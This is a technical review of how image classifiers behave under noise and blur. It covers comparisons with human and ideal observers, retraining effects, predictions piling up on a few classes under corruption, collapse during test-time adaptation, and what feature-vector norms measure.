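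The result for the vertical strokes is also relevant to the objection that people are not ideal observers to compare networks with. People beat every network at the strongest setting before the extra training, but their best score on this distortion, averaged over all strengths, was 55.3 per cent. The images evidently contained a lot of information that people could not use. Li and colleagues suspect that the retrained network relied on different features from those people use. That would matter for a study of human vision, but an ideal observer may use any feature that predicts the class.

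People's success therefore shows that an image still contains information about its class, but they may also fail on images that contain it. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) analysed human answers to 65 combinations of distortion and strength, from a later dataset of the kind that Geirhos and colleagues had collected. People did better than chance in 54 of them. Xu and colleagues left out the most extreme conditions, where people were at chance, because they judged that such images lack the information needed for recognition. This is sensible for comparing the mistakes of networks and people, but a network trained on those images might still classify some of them correctly.

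Xu and colleagues also point out that people have no defined training set, so nobody can say exactly which images are unfamiliar to them. Human errors may be partly due to unfamiliarity, and seeing each image for only 200 milliseconds makes errors more likely. Human accuracy therefore underestimates $A^*$, so the comparison is more likely to overstate the loss of information than to understate it.

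The networks that Xu and colleagues examined were typically more accurate than people on undamaged or lightly distorted images, but people often did better under stronger blur. The particular mistakes were more informative than accuracy. Under moderate distortion, people often agreed on the same wrong category, and the networks shared some of these mistakes. When independent observers all make the same mistake, the image itself probably looks more like the wrong class, as with the 5 that noise had turned into an 8. But overall, one person's errors predicted another person's better than any network's errors did, so at least some of the networks' errors must depend on how they process the image.

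### What the retrained network has learned

Besides making the degradation familiar, retraining may change which information in an image a network uses. Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) analysed an extreme case in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*. They used three sets of small greyscale images, each with ten classes: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and Japanese characters (KMNIST). Each pixel in the training images had a probability $p$ of being replaced by a random grey value. They left the labels and the test images uncorrupted. The networks were fully connected, meaning that each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer.

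At $p = 0.75$ a person can barely recognise the training images, but the networks still classified 80 to 90 per cent of the clean digits correctly, and 70 to 80 per cent of the clothes and characters. As $p$ approaches 1, Tahmassebpur and colleagues showed, the networks come to follow a very simple rule. They compare the test image with the average training image, or centroid, of each class, and choose the class with the highest score:

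$$s_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k\,(\bar{x}^{\,i}_k - \bar{x}_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the brightness of pixel $k$ in the test image, and $d$ is the number of pixels. The average brightness of pixel $k$ over the clean versions of the training images is $\bar{x}^{\,i}_k$ for class $i$ and $\bar{x}_k$ for all classes together.

Heavy noise makes strokes and outlines much harder to learn than the average brightness of each pixel. If a pixel is on average 0.2 brighter in one class than in another, on a scale from 0 to 1, and noise replaces 95 per cent of the pixels, the difference shrinks to 0.01. That is too small to see in a single image, where the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.29, but averaging over 5,000 images reduces the noise to 0.004 and makes the difference clear. A pattern that depends on two particular pixels together survives only if both are intact, which happens in one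 image in 400. Strokes and outlines consist of many such combinations.

Tahmassebpur and colleagues derived the rule for infinitely wide networks and tested it on networks 2,048 units wide, trained on 4,000 images at values of $p$ from 0.90 to 1.00. With an added term for random fluctuations, the rule predicted the networks' accuracy well. When $p$ was below about 0.9, the networks were noticeably more accurate than the rule predicted, presumably because they could again learn more than averages. The result also held for Gaussian noise, deeper networks and several kinds of unit.

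This complicates any attempt to remove the confound by making noise familiar through retraining. Suppose a researcher retrains a classifier on very noisy images and then finds an internal signal that tracks uncertainty as it should. If the retrained network now classifies images by comparing them with ten averages, the finding may not apply to the original network, which could use strokes and outlines. Few experiments change the training data this drastically. Geirhos and colleagues, for instance, trained convolutional networks on photographs with noise levels ranging from none to severe, and nothing suggests that these networks became centroid classifiers. But the centroid result shows that a network can become familiar with noise by adopting a different decision rule, so researchers who retrain a network need to check which rule it has learned.

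Familiarity also depends on the amount of noise. When Tahmassebpur and colleagues added noise to the digits in both training and testing, accuracy was highest when the two noise levels were about equal. A network trained at one fixed noise level is therefore well matched to only one part of a severity scale. Along the rest of the scale, the mismatch between training and test noise still varies together with the loss of information.

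The word "unfamiliar" can also mislead when a distortion removes the only cue a network knows how to use. For example, a network might recognise cats by the texture of their fur. Blur removes the texture but leaves the outline, and after training on blurred images the network recovers by using the outline. The blurred image contained enough information to classify the cat, but the original network could not use it, so low confidence would have been appropriate. Xu and colleagues similarly infer that a network that suffers more than people from a distortion probably relies more on the features that the distortion disrupts.

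Retraining the whole network can't distinguish a lost cue from one that is present but misread. Smaller changes can, such as the linear correction that Sridhar and colleagues applied to the logits without changing the features. Retraining only the output layer would be an intermediate test. If that restores accuracy, the old features still contained the information. If only full retraining restores accuracy, the information was in the pixels but may have been missing from the old features.

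### Images with known class probabilities

People and retrained networks are both substitutes for an ideal observer. Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, created images for which a computer can work out the ideal observer's answer. They started from photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals and trained a normalizing flow on each class. A flow is a reversible network that turns an image into random numbers and back again, and it gives the exact probability density of any image under its model. Khorasani and colleagues then froze the flows and used them to generate new labelled images. Bayes' rule gives the class probabilities for an image $x$:

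$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,\pi_y}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,\pi_{y'}}$$

where $p(x \mid y)$ is the density from the flow for class $y$ and $\pi_y$ is the frequency of that class. In this artificial world, the best possible accuracy is 99.77 per cent, and an image supplies 1.577 of the 1.585 bits needed to identify one of three classes. The known probabilities also let Khorasani and colleagues divide a classifier's loss into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. "Exact" may need some qualification, because they mention a smoothing temperature of 500 for the animal images. If they divided the logarithms of the densities by it, the resulting probabilities are less extreme than Bayes' rule alone would make them.

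One of their experiments varied noise and class frequencies independently. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on 5,000 generated images. They added Gaussian noise, measuring its standard deviation on a brightness scale from −1 to 1. They then tested each network on held-out images from its own altered set and on 2,000 clean, balanced images.

| Training images | Accuracy on held-back images of the same kind | Accuracy on clean test images |
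|---|---|---|
| Balanced, no noise | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Classes in proportions 70/20/10, no noise | 98.8% | 97.4% |
| Balanced, noise of 0.05 | 98.1% | 97.6% |
| Balanced, noise of 0.10 | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| Balanced, noise of 0.15 | 98.0% | 76.9% |

The middle column shows that networks trained with the strongest noise classified other noisy images almost as well as the first network classified clean ones, so the noise left nearly all the information about the class intact. This contradicts the explanation Khorasani and colleagues give for the drop to 76.9 per cent, which is that noise destroys the features classifiers depend on. The networks trained with the strongest noise did poorly on clean images, which were unfamiliar to them. The size of this effect is uncertain, since the accuracies in the three runs had a standard deviation of 13 points. The effect also did not appear in the digit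 networks of Tahmassebpur and colleagues, which always did best on clean images, whatever noise they had trained on.

Khorasani and colleagues also conclude that noise does far more harm than unequal class frequencies when both change the distribution of the images by a comparable amount. But they measure that change with a Kullback-Leibler divergence calculated only from the class frequencies, which noise doesn't alter. The table shows that these noise levels could do more harm than these class frequencies, but it doesn't show that the two changes were comparable in size.

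The experiment doesn't measure lost information directly, because Khorasani and colleagues computed no class probabilities for the noisy images. Computing them would require averaging each flow's density over all the clean images that the noise could have turned into the noisy one, and then applying Bayes' rule. Giving a noisy image to flows that describe clean ones would repeat the mistake of the one-feature classifier that kept computing $2x$ when $0.5x$ was correct. The averaging is hard for images with many thousands of pixel values, though it might be feasible for small ones. The generated pictures are also smoother than photographs, with 56 to 69 per cent of the texture variance, so blur would have less fine detail to remove. Even an exact measurement on these images could therefore understate how much information blur removes from a photograph.

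## Why do predictions pile up on a few classes under noise and blur?

In the experiments with twelve kinds of degradation, the networks assigned most images to a few classes as the degradation increased. This can happen even when every output is nearly uniform across the classes, so describing it requires both the entropy of each output and the entropy of the predicted classes across images.

Softmax entropy comes from the probabilities for one image. Response distribution entropy ignores the probabilities and uses only the chosen classes, counted over a whole set of images. If $q_k$ is the share of images for which the network chose class $k$, then

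$$H_{\text{resp}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \log_2 q_k$$

The base-2 logarithm gives the result in bits, so with 16 classes the maximum is 4.

Suppose a network gives every image a probability of 0.10 for "bottle" and 0.06 for each of the other 15 classes. The softmax entropy is 3.985 bits for every image, almost the maximum. But the network always answers "bottle", so the response distribution entropy is 0. Conversely, a network that gives one class a probability of 1 on every image, and chooses all 16 classes equally often, has a softmax entropy of 0 and a response distribution entropy of 4 bits.

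Low response distribution entropy is not necessarily a fault. Someone who can't make out anything in the images but knows that bottles are slightly more common than other objects does best by always answering "bottle". However, an ideal observer's mean probability for a class, taken over many images, must equal the share of images that belong to that class. With 16 equally common classes, the mean for "bottle" should be 0.0625, so a mean of 0.10 is too high.

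### Bottles and dogs in 2017

*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) measured response distribution entropy in people and in the networks AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. The noise experiment added uniform noise to greyscale photographs at 30 per cent contrast. At a noise width of 0.35, meaning that a pixel could shift by up to 0.35 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, all three networks were at chance, while people still did better.

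| Network | Favoured category at width 0.35 | Share of answers | Highest entropy this share allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | bottle | 92.3% | 0.69 bits |
| GoogLeNet | bottle | 85.7% | 1.15 bits |
| VGG-16 | dog | 62.5% | 2.42 bits |

The entropies in the last column are calculated as if the remaining answers were spread evenly over the other 15 categories, so the true values could be lower. At widths of 0.6 and more, AlexNet and GoogLeNet answered "bottle" almost every time, with entropy close to 0 bits, while people still spread their answers fairly evenly.

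The class predicted most often usually differed between networks and between kinds of distortion, and did not reflect how common the classes were in the training data. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the networks were not defaulting to the training frequencies, which would have been sensible for images without any signal. They suspected that the networks treat noise as part of an object's texture, while people see it as a layer in front of the object.

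The method of converting the networks' outputs into answers may have contributed. The networks chose among 1,000 classes, and the category of the most probable relevant class counted as the answer. ImageNet has over a hundred dog breeds, so when the probabilities are nearly equal, the most probable class is more likely to be a dog than a member of a smaller category. This might explain some of VGG-16's "dog" answers, but it hardly explains the "bottle" answers, since far fewer classes are bottles.

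### How a network can drift towards a constant answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, offer a mechanism. They found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's output often approaches a constant. This constant tends to be close to the best answer the network could give without seeing the input at all:

$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

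Here $y_i$ are the $N$ training labels and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. For cross-entropy, which most classifiers use, the best constant prediction gives each class its frequency in the training data. For CIFAR-10, this is 10 per cent for each class.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews. The unfamiliar inputs included corrupted CIFAR-10 images, sketches of ImageNet objects, skin lesions photographed in another country and blurred faces. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training set, with a score of 0.5 if the two were indistinguishable and 1 if they were perfectly separated. For the classifiers being tested, they measured how far the output was from the best constant answer using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.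 Outputs were generally closer to the constant answer on test sets with higher scores.

Their explanation has four steps:

1. Training images produce features that lie mostly along a limited set of directions, and the weights of the next layer adapt to those directions. Features of unfamiliar images lie partly outside them.
2. The weights respond weakly to the part that lies outside, so the signal shrinks. Later layers shrink it further.
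3. Each layer also adds fixed numbers, called biases, that do not depend on the image. As the signal from the image fades, the biases increasingly determine the output.
4. The biases alone lead to an output close to the best constant answer.

Kang and colleagues checked these steps on rotated digits and noisy CIFAR-10 images. To test the last step, they set the features in a late layer to zero, and the output closely matched the class frequencies. The shrinking also appeared in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on sketches and other artistic renditions.

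As features fade, the output layer's biases can push predictions towards one class. Suppose the biases are 0 for cat, 0.1 for dog and 0.3 for fox. The features of a clean cat photograph add 6 to the cat logit, and those of a clean dog photograph add 6 to the dog logit. The network classifies both correctly, with confidence above 99 per cent. If the features shrink to 2 per cent of their original size, they add only 0.12. The cat photograph then has logits of 0.12, 0.1 and 0.3, and the dog photograph has 0, 0.22 and 0.3. The network predicts "fox" for both, with a confidence of about 38 per cent. Halving the feature in the one-feature classifier changed no predictions because that classifier had no bias.

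This account has exceptions. Adversarial images, which an attacker changes slightly to cause a mistake, produced larger features in a digit classifier and moved its output further from the constant. In a network that estimates age from faces, blur shrank the features, but impulse noise enlarged them and raised the estimated age. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network responded to the uneven texture as it would to wrinkles. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) adds that networks with unbounded numerical outputs and no normalisation layers can diverge instead of approaching a constant.

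### Does this explain the bottles?

The 2017 study found that the categories networks choose do not revert to the training frequencies, and Kang and colleagues found that networks' probabilities often do. Both can be true. If a network's probabilities matched the training frequencies exactly, it would always choose the most common class, so its answers would not match those frequencies. If the classes were equally common, tiny differences between the probabilities would decide every answer, and these differences could easily vary from one network to another. In the bottle example, a lead of 0.51 in the logits is enough to decide the answer.

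So both findings could be true of the same network. This is an inference, because the chosen categories alone do not show how close the probabilities were to the training frequencies.

But biases cannot be the whole explanation, because the favoured category usually changed with the distortion. A network's biases are the same for every distortion, so on their own they would make AlexNet favour the same category under noise and under low contrast. Some trace of the distortion must therefore have reached the output and favoured a particular class. The wrinkles would be one example, and if networks treat noise as texture, that would be another. When the probabilities are almost equal, even a small shift towards the same class on every image can decide most of the answers.

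### The pile-up in newer networks

CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, is a useful test because its last step has no output biases. It converts an image into a feature vector and compares that vector with one text vector for each class, made from a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". All the vectors are scaled to length one, and CLIP predicts the class whose text vector aligns most closely with the image vector, as measured by the cosine between them. Short feature vectors and output biases therefore cannot cause a pile-up at this step.

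CLIP favours some classes more strongly on corrupted images than on clean ones. In *Panda*, Deng, Bao and colleagues (2025) averaged CLIP's probabilities for each class over each corrupted version of CIFAR-10, then added up the differences between these averages and the true class shares. The total was larger for all 15 corruptions than for clean images.

Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, found that CLIP's feature vectors become more alike, both within and between classes, as severity rises. Across 76 versions of CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with the spread of the class averages. In their theoretical model, the encoder adds a component for the corruption to every image's features. Because the total length of the feature vector is fixed, this shared component reduces the class's share. For example, if the class contributes 20 units of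 squared length and other content contributes 60, the class accounts for 25 per cent of the total. If the corruption then adds 100 shared units and 20 units of random noise, the class accounts for only 10 per cent, and half of the total is the same in every image.

Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, measured the average cosine between pairs of CLIP's image features on CIFAR-10. It was 0.79 for clean images and 0.92 under severe Gaussian noise. Most kinds of blur had a weaker effect, with values between 0.82 and 0.85. They also proved that if all features lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one direction, the average probability of the class nearest to that direction is at least

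$$1-(K-1)\exp\!\left(-\frac{\rho-2\varepsilon}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the lead of that class over the runner-up, measured in cosine, and $\tau$ is a fixed scale factor. The result requires $\rho > 2\varepsilon$, in which case every image gets the same answer.

The measured features are far from this extreme. An average cosine of 0.92 implies that some features are at least 0.29 from any common direction, so the lead would have to exceed 0.57. If every image got the same answer, accuracy on ten equally common classes would be 10 per cent, but CLIP was right for about 45 per cent of the noisy images. The proof therefore shows that every image would get the same answer if the features became much more alike, but it does not show how large the pile-up is at the measured level.

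Deng and colleagues found more direct evidence of a shared component. They cut a batch of corrupted images into patches and shuffled the patches into new images that kept the corruption but showed no recognisable objects. They then subtracted a multiple of the shuffled images' average feature vector from each original image's features. This reduced the bias under all 15 corruptions and raised CLIP's mean accuracy from 59.0 to 61.6 per cent. Within a batch, the subtraction changes each class's score by the same amount for every image. As with the linear correction for the brain scans, the extra correct answers must therefore come from information that the features already contained. But the shuffled patches also retain whatever ordinary photographs have in common, so the correction may not be specific to the corruption.

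Classifiers other than CLIP show the effect too. Islam and colleagues collected votes from a mixed group of networks and found that, on CIFAR-10, severe noise often increased the share of votes for "frog" and blur often increased the share for "cat". On handwritten digits, impulse noise and changed brightness shifted votes towards 8. Brightness had little effect on the class shares in CIFAR-10, though, so whether a class is favoured, and which one, depends on both the corruption and the dataset.

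### When adaptation turns a bias into collapse

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network to the unlabelled images it receives in use. Tent, a widely used method, changes a few settings in the normalisation layers to lower the softmax entropy, aiming to restore the confidence lost to corruption. But this objective does not require the answers to be right or to differ between images, so a network that gives every image the same answer with full confidence meets it perfectly.

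In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) counted a ResNet-50's predictions before and after such an adaptation. For ImageNet-C, the network had trained on ImageNet. For the tissue samples, it had trained on images from one hospital and was then given images from others.

| Test images | Class | True share | Answers before | Answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
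| ImageNet-C, fog, severity 5 | geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Tissue samples, hospital 5 | normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Tissue samples, hospital 4 | normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |

Fog may simply look like a geyser's steam. The noise had almost no effect on the class shares, so noise does not always produce a pile-up. Nielen and colleagues argue that the bias present before adaptation causes the collapse. Four cases are too few to establish this, but the researchers also gave less weight during adaptation to images whose predicted class was over-represented. The network then did not collapse under fog, and its mean accuracy at severity 5 of ImageNet-C was 49.7 per cent, compared with 32.2 per cent with Tent.

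They attribute the bias to feature clusters from different classes merging while the decision boundary stays in place. However, *HOLE* (2025) tested a vision transformer on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and found that under the strongest Gaussian noise, the number of clusters rose from 33 to 128, but most still contained images of a single class. Merging may therefore explain the bias in some networks without being a general effect of corruption.

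Kang and Guo show why lowering entropy makes an existing bias worse. If every image in a batch has the same top class, the average probability of that class must be at least $\exp(-H)$, where $H$ is the mean softmax entropy calculated with natural logarithms. The average is therefore at least 37 per cent at an entropy of 1 and at least 90 per cent at an entropy of 0.1. In their tests, Tent made six of seven CLIP-type models collapse on at least some corruptions of CIFAR-10. In these cases, one class received between 61 and 96 per cent of the predictions on average, depending on the model. The seventh model's accuracy rose from 75.9 to 84.5 per cent. According to *ZeroSiam* (2025), models that are less accurate to begin with are more likely to collapse.

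After such a collapse, softmax entropy is low because the adaptation lowered it. An experimenter who compared entropy before and after adaptation would see uncertainty fall even though accuracy had also fallen.

### What the pile-up does to an uncertainty experiment

Even without adaptation, a favoured class distorts the comparison between confidence and accuracy. Suppose, for the one-feature classifier, that a corruption adds 1 to the feature of every image and changes nothing else. Subtracting 1 would undo the shift, so no information is lost and an ideal observer would still be right 84.1 per cent of the time. But the classifier still computes $2x$, so every logit is too high by 2.

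| True class | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (favoured) | 84.1% | 97.7% | 84.1% | 94.0% |
| Negative | 84.1% | 50.0% | 84.1% | 77.8% |
| Both | 84.1% | 73.9% | 84.1% | 85.9% |

The ideal observer's average uncertainty is the same as before, but confidence rises for one class and falls for the other. Average confidence across the two classes rises slightly, while accuracy falls by ten points. A researcher who tested only positive images would conclude that the corruption made the task easier.

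The favoured class also affects comparisons between right and wrong answers. If noise makes a network answer "frog" too often, a disproportionate share of its correct answers will be for photographs of frogs. A unit that responds to frogs will then be more active when the network is right and will predict correctness on new noisy images too, so it could easily be mistaken for a signal of certainty. Comparing right and wrong answers within each true class removes this confound, provided each class has enough of both.

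The simplest check is to count the answers for each class, separately for every corruption and severity, because pooling can hide a pile-up. If each of five corruptions pushes all the answers onto a different class, the response distribution entropy is 0 for each corruption but 2.32 bits for all of them together. Islam and colleagues plot the class shares from largest to smallest, which shows how uneven they are. The plot also needs class names, because otherwise a pile-up on "frog" looks the same as one on "cat".

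A confusion matrix, which records how often each true class receives each answer, also shows where the extra answers come from. If the columns stand for answers, a pile-up fills one column from top to bottom, whereas confusion between cats and dogs fills only a few cells. In the 2017 study, Geirhos and colleagues subtracted the networks' matrices from people's at noise levels where networks and people were about equally accurate. The matrices were similar with little noise but differed widely with more.

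Averaging the probabilities is a less sensitive check than counting the answers. In the bottle example, the averaged probabilities differ from equal shares by a total of only 0.075, while the counted answers differ by 1.875, the largest possible amount. Jang and Chung (2024), in *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation*, had the same problem when testing a network on noisy batches in which one class was increasingly common. The average probabilities first moved away from equal shares, then moved back because the individual predictions had become less confident. Jang and Chung therefore also measured the average distance of each image's own probabilities from equal shares.

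Calibration can look good for the wrong reason too. The network that always predicts "bottle" with probability 0.10 is right for 6.25 per cent of a balanced set, so its confidence is off by less than 4 points overall. Only a breakdown by true class shows that it is always right and 90 points underconfident on bottles, and always wrong and 10 points overconfident on everything else.

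## Does the size of a network's activations measure uncertainty or image quality?

When a network's features shrink toward zero on unfamiliar images, its confidence usually falls too. Some researchers therefore treat the length of the feature vector, called the feature norm, as a sign of the network's certainty. Others use the norm to measure image quality or to detect unfamiliar images. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared features, so a vector with the entries 3 and 4 has a norm of 5.

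### Length and direction

If $f$ is the feature vector, and class $k$ has the weight vector $w_k$ and the bias $b_k$, the logit of that class is

$$z_k = \|w_k\|\,\|f\|\cos\theta_k + b_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the two vectors. The feature norm $\|f\|$ is the same for every class. If the biases are negligible, halving it halves every logit, which lowers confidence without changing the answer, as with the cat photograph. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, which become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 with half the norm. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, accordingly relate the norm to the network's overall confidence, and the direction to how well the image agrees with each class.

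But confidence depends on both. Suppose a network has two classes, cat and dog, whose weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular.

| Norm | Direction of the feature vector | Cat logit | Dog logit | Probability of cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Straight at cat | 4.00 | 0.00 | 98.2% |
| 1 | Straight at cat | 1.00 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| 4 | Midway | 2.83 | 2.83 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 5 degrees from midway, towards cat | 3.06 | 2.57 | 62.1% |
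| 40 | 5 degrees from midway, towards cat | 30.64 | 25.71 | 99.3% |

A long vector does not guarantee a confident answer, because a vector that points midway between the two classes gives each a probability of 50 per cent, whatever its length. But if the vector points even slightly closer to cat, making it long enough brings the probability of cat close to 100 per cent.

### What the norm follows in face recognition

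The link between norm and image quality has been studied most thoroughly in face recognition, where surveillance footage contains many faces too blurred to identify. A face-recognition network learns to classify faces, treating each person as a class. After training, it compares two photographs by the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors, so the norm does not affect the match. Many training losses also remove the effect of the norm by rescaling all feature vectors to the same length before calculating probabilities.

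Kim, Jain and Liu (2022), in *AdaFace*, found that the norm nevertheless correlates with image quality. They took 1,534 random training images, including some they had cropped, blurred by resizing or changed in colour and brightness, and scored each with BRISQUE, a standard algorithm that rates quality without an undamaged original. By the end of training, the norm had a correlation of 0.52 with the quality score, although nobody had trained the network to produce this relationship. The correlation is substantial but accounts for only about 27 per cent of the variation. The probability that the network assigned to the correct person correlated less strongly with quality.

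Kim and colleagues distinguish an image's quality from its difficulty, which they describe as one minus the probability the network assigns to the right person. A sharp photograph can be difficult but still contain the clues that identify someone, so it is worth learning from. If a face is blurred beyond recognition, the network can lower its training loss only by using things like the colour of the clothes. Kim and colleagues therefore give difficult images less weight in training when the norm of the activations is small, which they treat as a sign of low quality.

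Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *MagFace*, had already trained the norm directly. Their loss sets a stricter standard for images with larger norms but also rewards a larger norm. The loss is therefore lower with a large norm when a face is easy to match, and with a small norm when it is hard to match. They proved that the best norm for an image rises as its vector turns towards the right person and away from the others. In such a network, the norm follows recognisability, which is how readily the network can match the face to the right person.

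To test the trained norm, Meng and colleagues discarded the images with the lowest scores and measured how often the network failed to match photographs of the same person among the rest. Discarding by norm left fewer of these errors than discarding by BRISQUE or two other general quality scores. As the norm rose from 20 to 40, the faces changed from blurred, partly covered or seen in profile to clear and frontal. A profile can be sharp, so a sharpness score would miss part of this change.

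The table shows how quality, recognisability and difficulty can come apart.

| Photograph | Image quality | Recognisability | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, frontal | High | High | Low |
| Sharp, in profile | High | Lower | Higher |
| Blurred beyond recognition | Low | Low | High |
| Sharp and frontal, but labelled with the wrong name | High | High | High |

In *Local and Global Feature Attention Fusion Network for Face Recognition*, Yu and Wei (2024) changed one property of a face at a time. Their network computes one feature vector for the whole face and another that concentrates on its parts.

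| Change | Correlation with whole-face norm | Correlation with norm for the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Head turned by up to 45 degrees | −0.44 | 0.03 |
| Stronger facial expression | 0.03 | −0.43 |
| Motion blur | −0.58 | −0.46 |

Only motion blur lowered both norms. Turning the head lowered the whole-face norm even though the photographs stayed sharp, so the whole-face norm doesn't measure photographic quality alone. Yu and Wei interpret both norms as measures of how useful the features are. But they didn't measure how much each change impaired recognition, so the correlations can't show whether the norms fell by the right amount.

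*FunFace* (Babnik, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) compared the activation norm of an AdaFace network with an image's utility, meaning how useful it is for recognising the person. Three specialised models estimated the utility of face photographs from the XQLFW dataset. With all three, the norm rose with utility among low-utility images but fell as utility rose among high-utility ones, so a large norm can come from a very useful image or a much less useful one. The utility scores are estimates, but discarding the images that one of the models scored lowest reduced matching errors, while discarding those with the lowest BRISQUE scores increased them.

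Babnik and colleagues then added a measure of utility to Kim and colleagues' training method. When both methods used the same altered training images, this raised the share of correct first matches on a set of very small faces only from 73.0 to 73.3 per cent. The reversal is therefore better evidence about what the norm means than about how much accuracy can be gained.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

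A second line of research uses the norm to detect off-distribution inputs. The idea is that training tunes a network's features to patterns in the training images, so an image without those patterns should activate those features only weakly. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, call this the familiarity hypothesis and say that existing methods for detecting unknown classes rely on it. *DAVIS* (2026) likewise treats stronger features for familiar images as a consistent property of well-trained networks.

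*On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) explains how familiarity could affect the norm even when the training loss uses only cosines. Such a loss depends only on a vector's direction, so each training step moves the vector perpendicular to its current direction, which makes it slightly longer. For example, a step of length 1 from a vector of length 10 gives a length of $\sqrt{101}$, or about 10.05. Common kinds of images receive more of these steps. In a simulation with four classes, the more frequent classes ended up with longer vectors.

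They found the same pattern in networks trained on photographs. After training on CIFAR-10, norms were slightly smaller for its test images than for the training images, and much smaller for CIFAR-100 images. Networks trained on CIFAR-100 had smaller norms for CIFAR-10 images, so simpler pictures in one dataset could not alone explain the difference. This mechanism might also explain the AdaFace result, since most face-training collections consist mainly of good photographs, but Kim and colleagues did not test it.

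In ordinary classifiers, whether unfamiliar images produce large or small norms depends heavily on the layer. In *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022) found that unfamiliar images produced large norms in the last block of layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, but small ones in the block before it. To choose a block without seeing the unfamiliar test images, they cut training images into nine pieces, shuffled the pieces and chose the block whose norm fell most on the shuffled versions.

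The last column below gives the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar when the threshold was set to accept 95 per cent of the familiar ones.

| Network | Training images | Chosen block | Unfamiliar images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | Second to last | 25.7% |
| WideResNet-28 | CIFAR-10 | Second to last | 13.5% |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | Third to last | 39.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Second to last | 35.5% |
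| VGG-16 | ImageNet | Last | 27.6% |
| MobileNetV3 | ImageNet | Last | 35.6% |

The results behind these averages vary widely between test sets. ResNet-18 missed 7.1 per cent of photographs of house numbers but 62.5 per cent of photographs of places. Changing the order of operations within its blocks lowered its average from 25.7 to 21.0 per cent.

The norm also depends on how much detail an image contains. Yu and colleagues found that the house numbers, which contain little detail, had small norms in every block except the last. In the early blocks, which respond to edges, highly detailed scenes had larger norms than familiar images. In those blocks, blur would probably lower the norm and pixel noise raise it, even if both made the class equally uncertain.

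*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) studied 44 ImageNet classifiers and found that unfamiliar images do not always produce smaller activation norms. In some networks, natural photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes produced larger norms than ImageNet photographs. Single-colour images often produced small norms. In many networks, the norm also varied greatly between and within classes.

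This variation interfered with detection by Mahalanobis distance from the training clusters. In a network called SwinV2-B, images with small norms seemed familiar whether they were or not. Müller and Hein rescaled every feature vector to length 1 before calculating the distance, which improved detection in 41 of the 44 networks. In SwinV2-B, the share of unfamiliar photographs missed fell from 58.2 to 31.3 per cent. The norm may still carry some information about familiarity.

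### What different readings of the norm predict

Two kinds of picture would help to show whether the size of a network's activations measures uncertainty or image quality. One is a sharp photograph of an animal that could be either a husky or a wolf. The other is a very grainy photograph of what is clearly a school bus.

| Reading | Sharp but ambiguous animal | Grainy but unmistakable bus |
|---|---|---|
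| Image quality | Large norm | Small norm |
| Familiarity | Large if training included many such animals | Small unless training included grainy images |
| Uncertainty about the class | Small norm | Large norm |
| Confidence gain | No fixed prediction | No fixed prediction |

The quality and uncertainty explanations predict opposite results for both pictures. Tests that only blur clear pictures can't distinguish the two explanations, because blurring lowers quality and raises uncertainty at the same time. If the norm measures familiarity instead, it depends on the training data, so the same grainy bus could have a small norm in one network and a large norm in another.

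A confidence gain is a factor that multiplies the preference among classes set by the vector's direction. The term describes how the norm affects the output but doesn't explain what makes the norm large or small. The norm could therefore act as a gain and still vary with image quality, familiarity or uncertainty.

### Testing the case for uncertainty

The best reason to think the norm represents uncertainty is that the network's output depends on it. Lengthening a feature vector lowers the training loss if the vector points towards the right class and raises the loss if it points towards the wrong one. Training therefore favours short vectors for doubtful images. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) reports results that fit this account. Better classifiers had longer feature vectors overall, but images of unknown classes and others that the paper calls uncertain still had smaller norms. The norm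 alone was also a good indicator of unknown classes.

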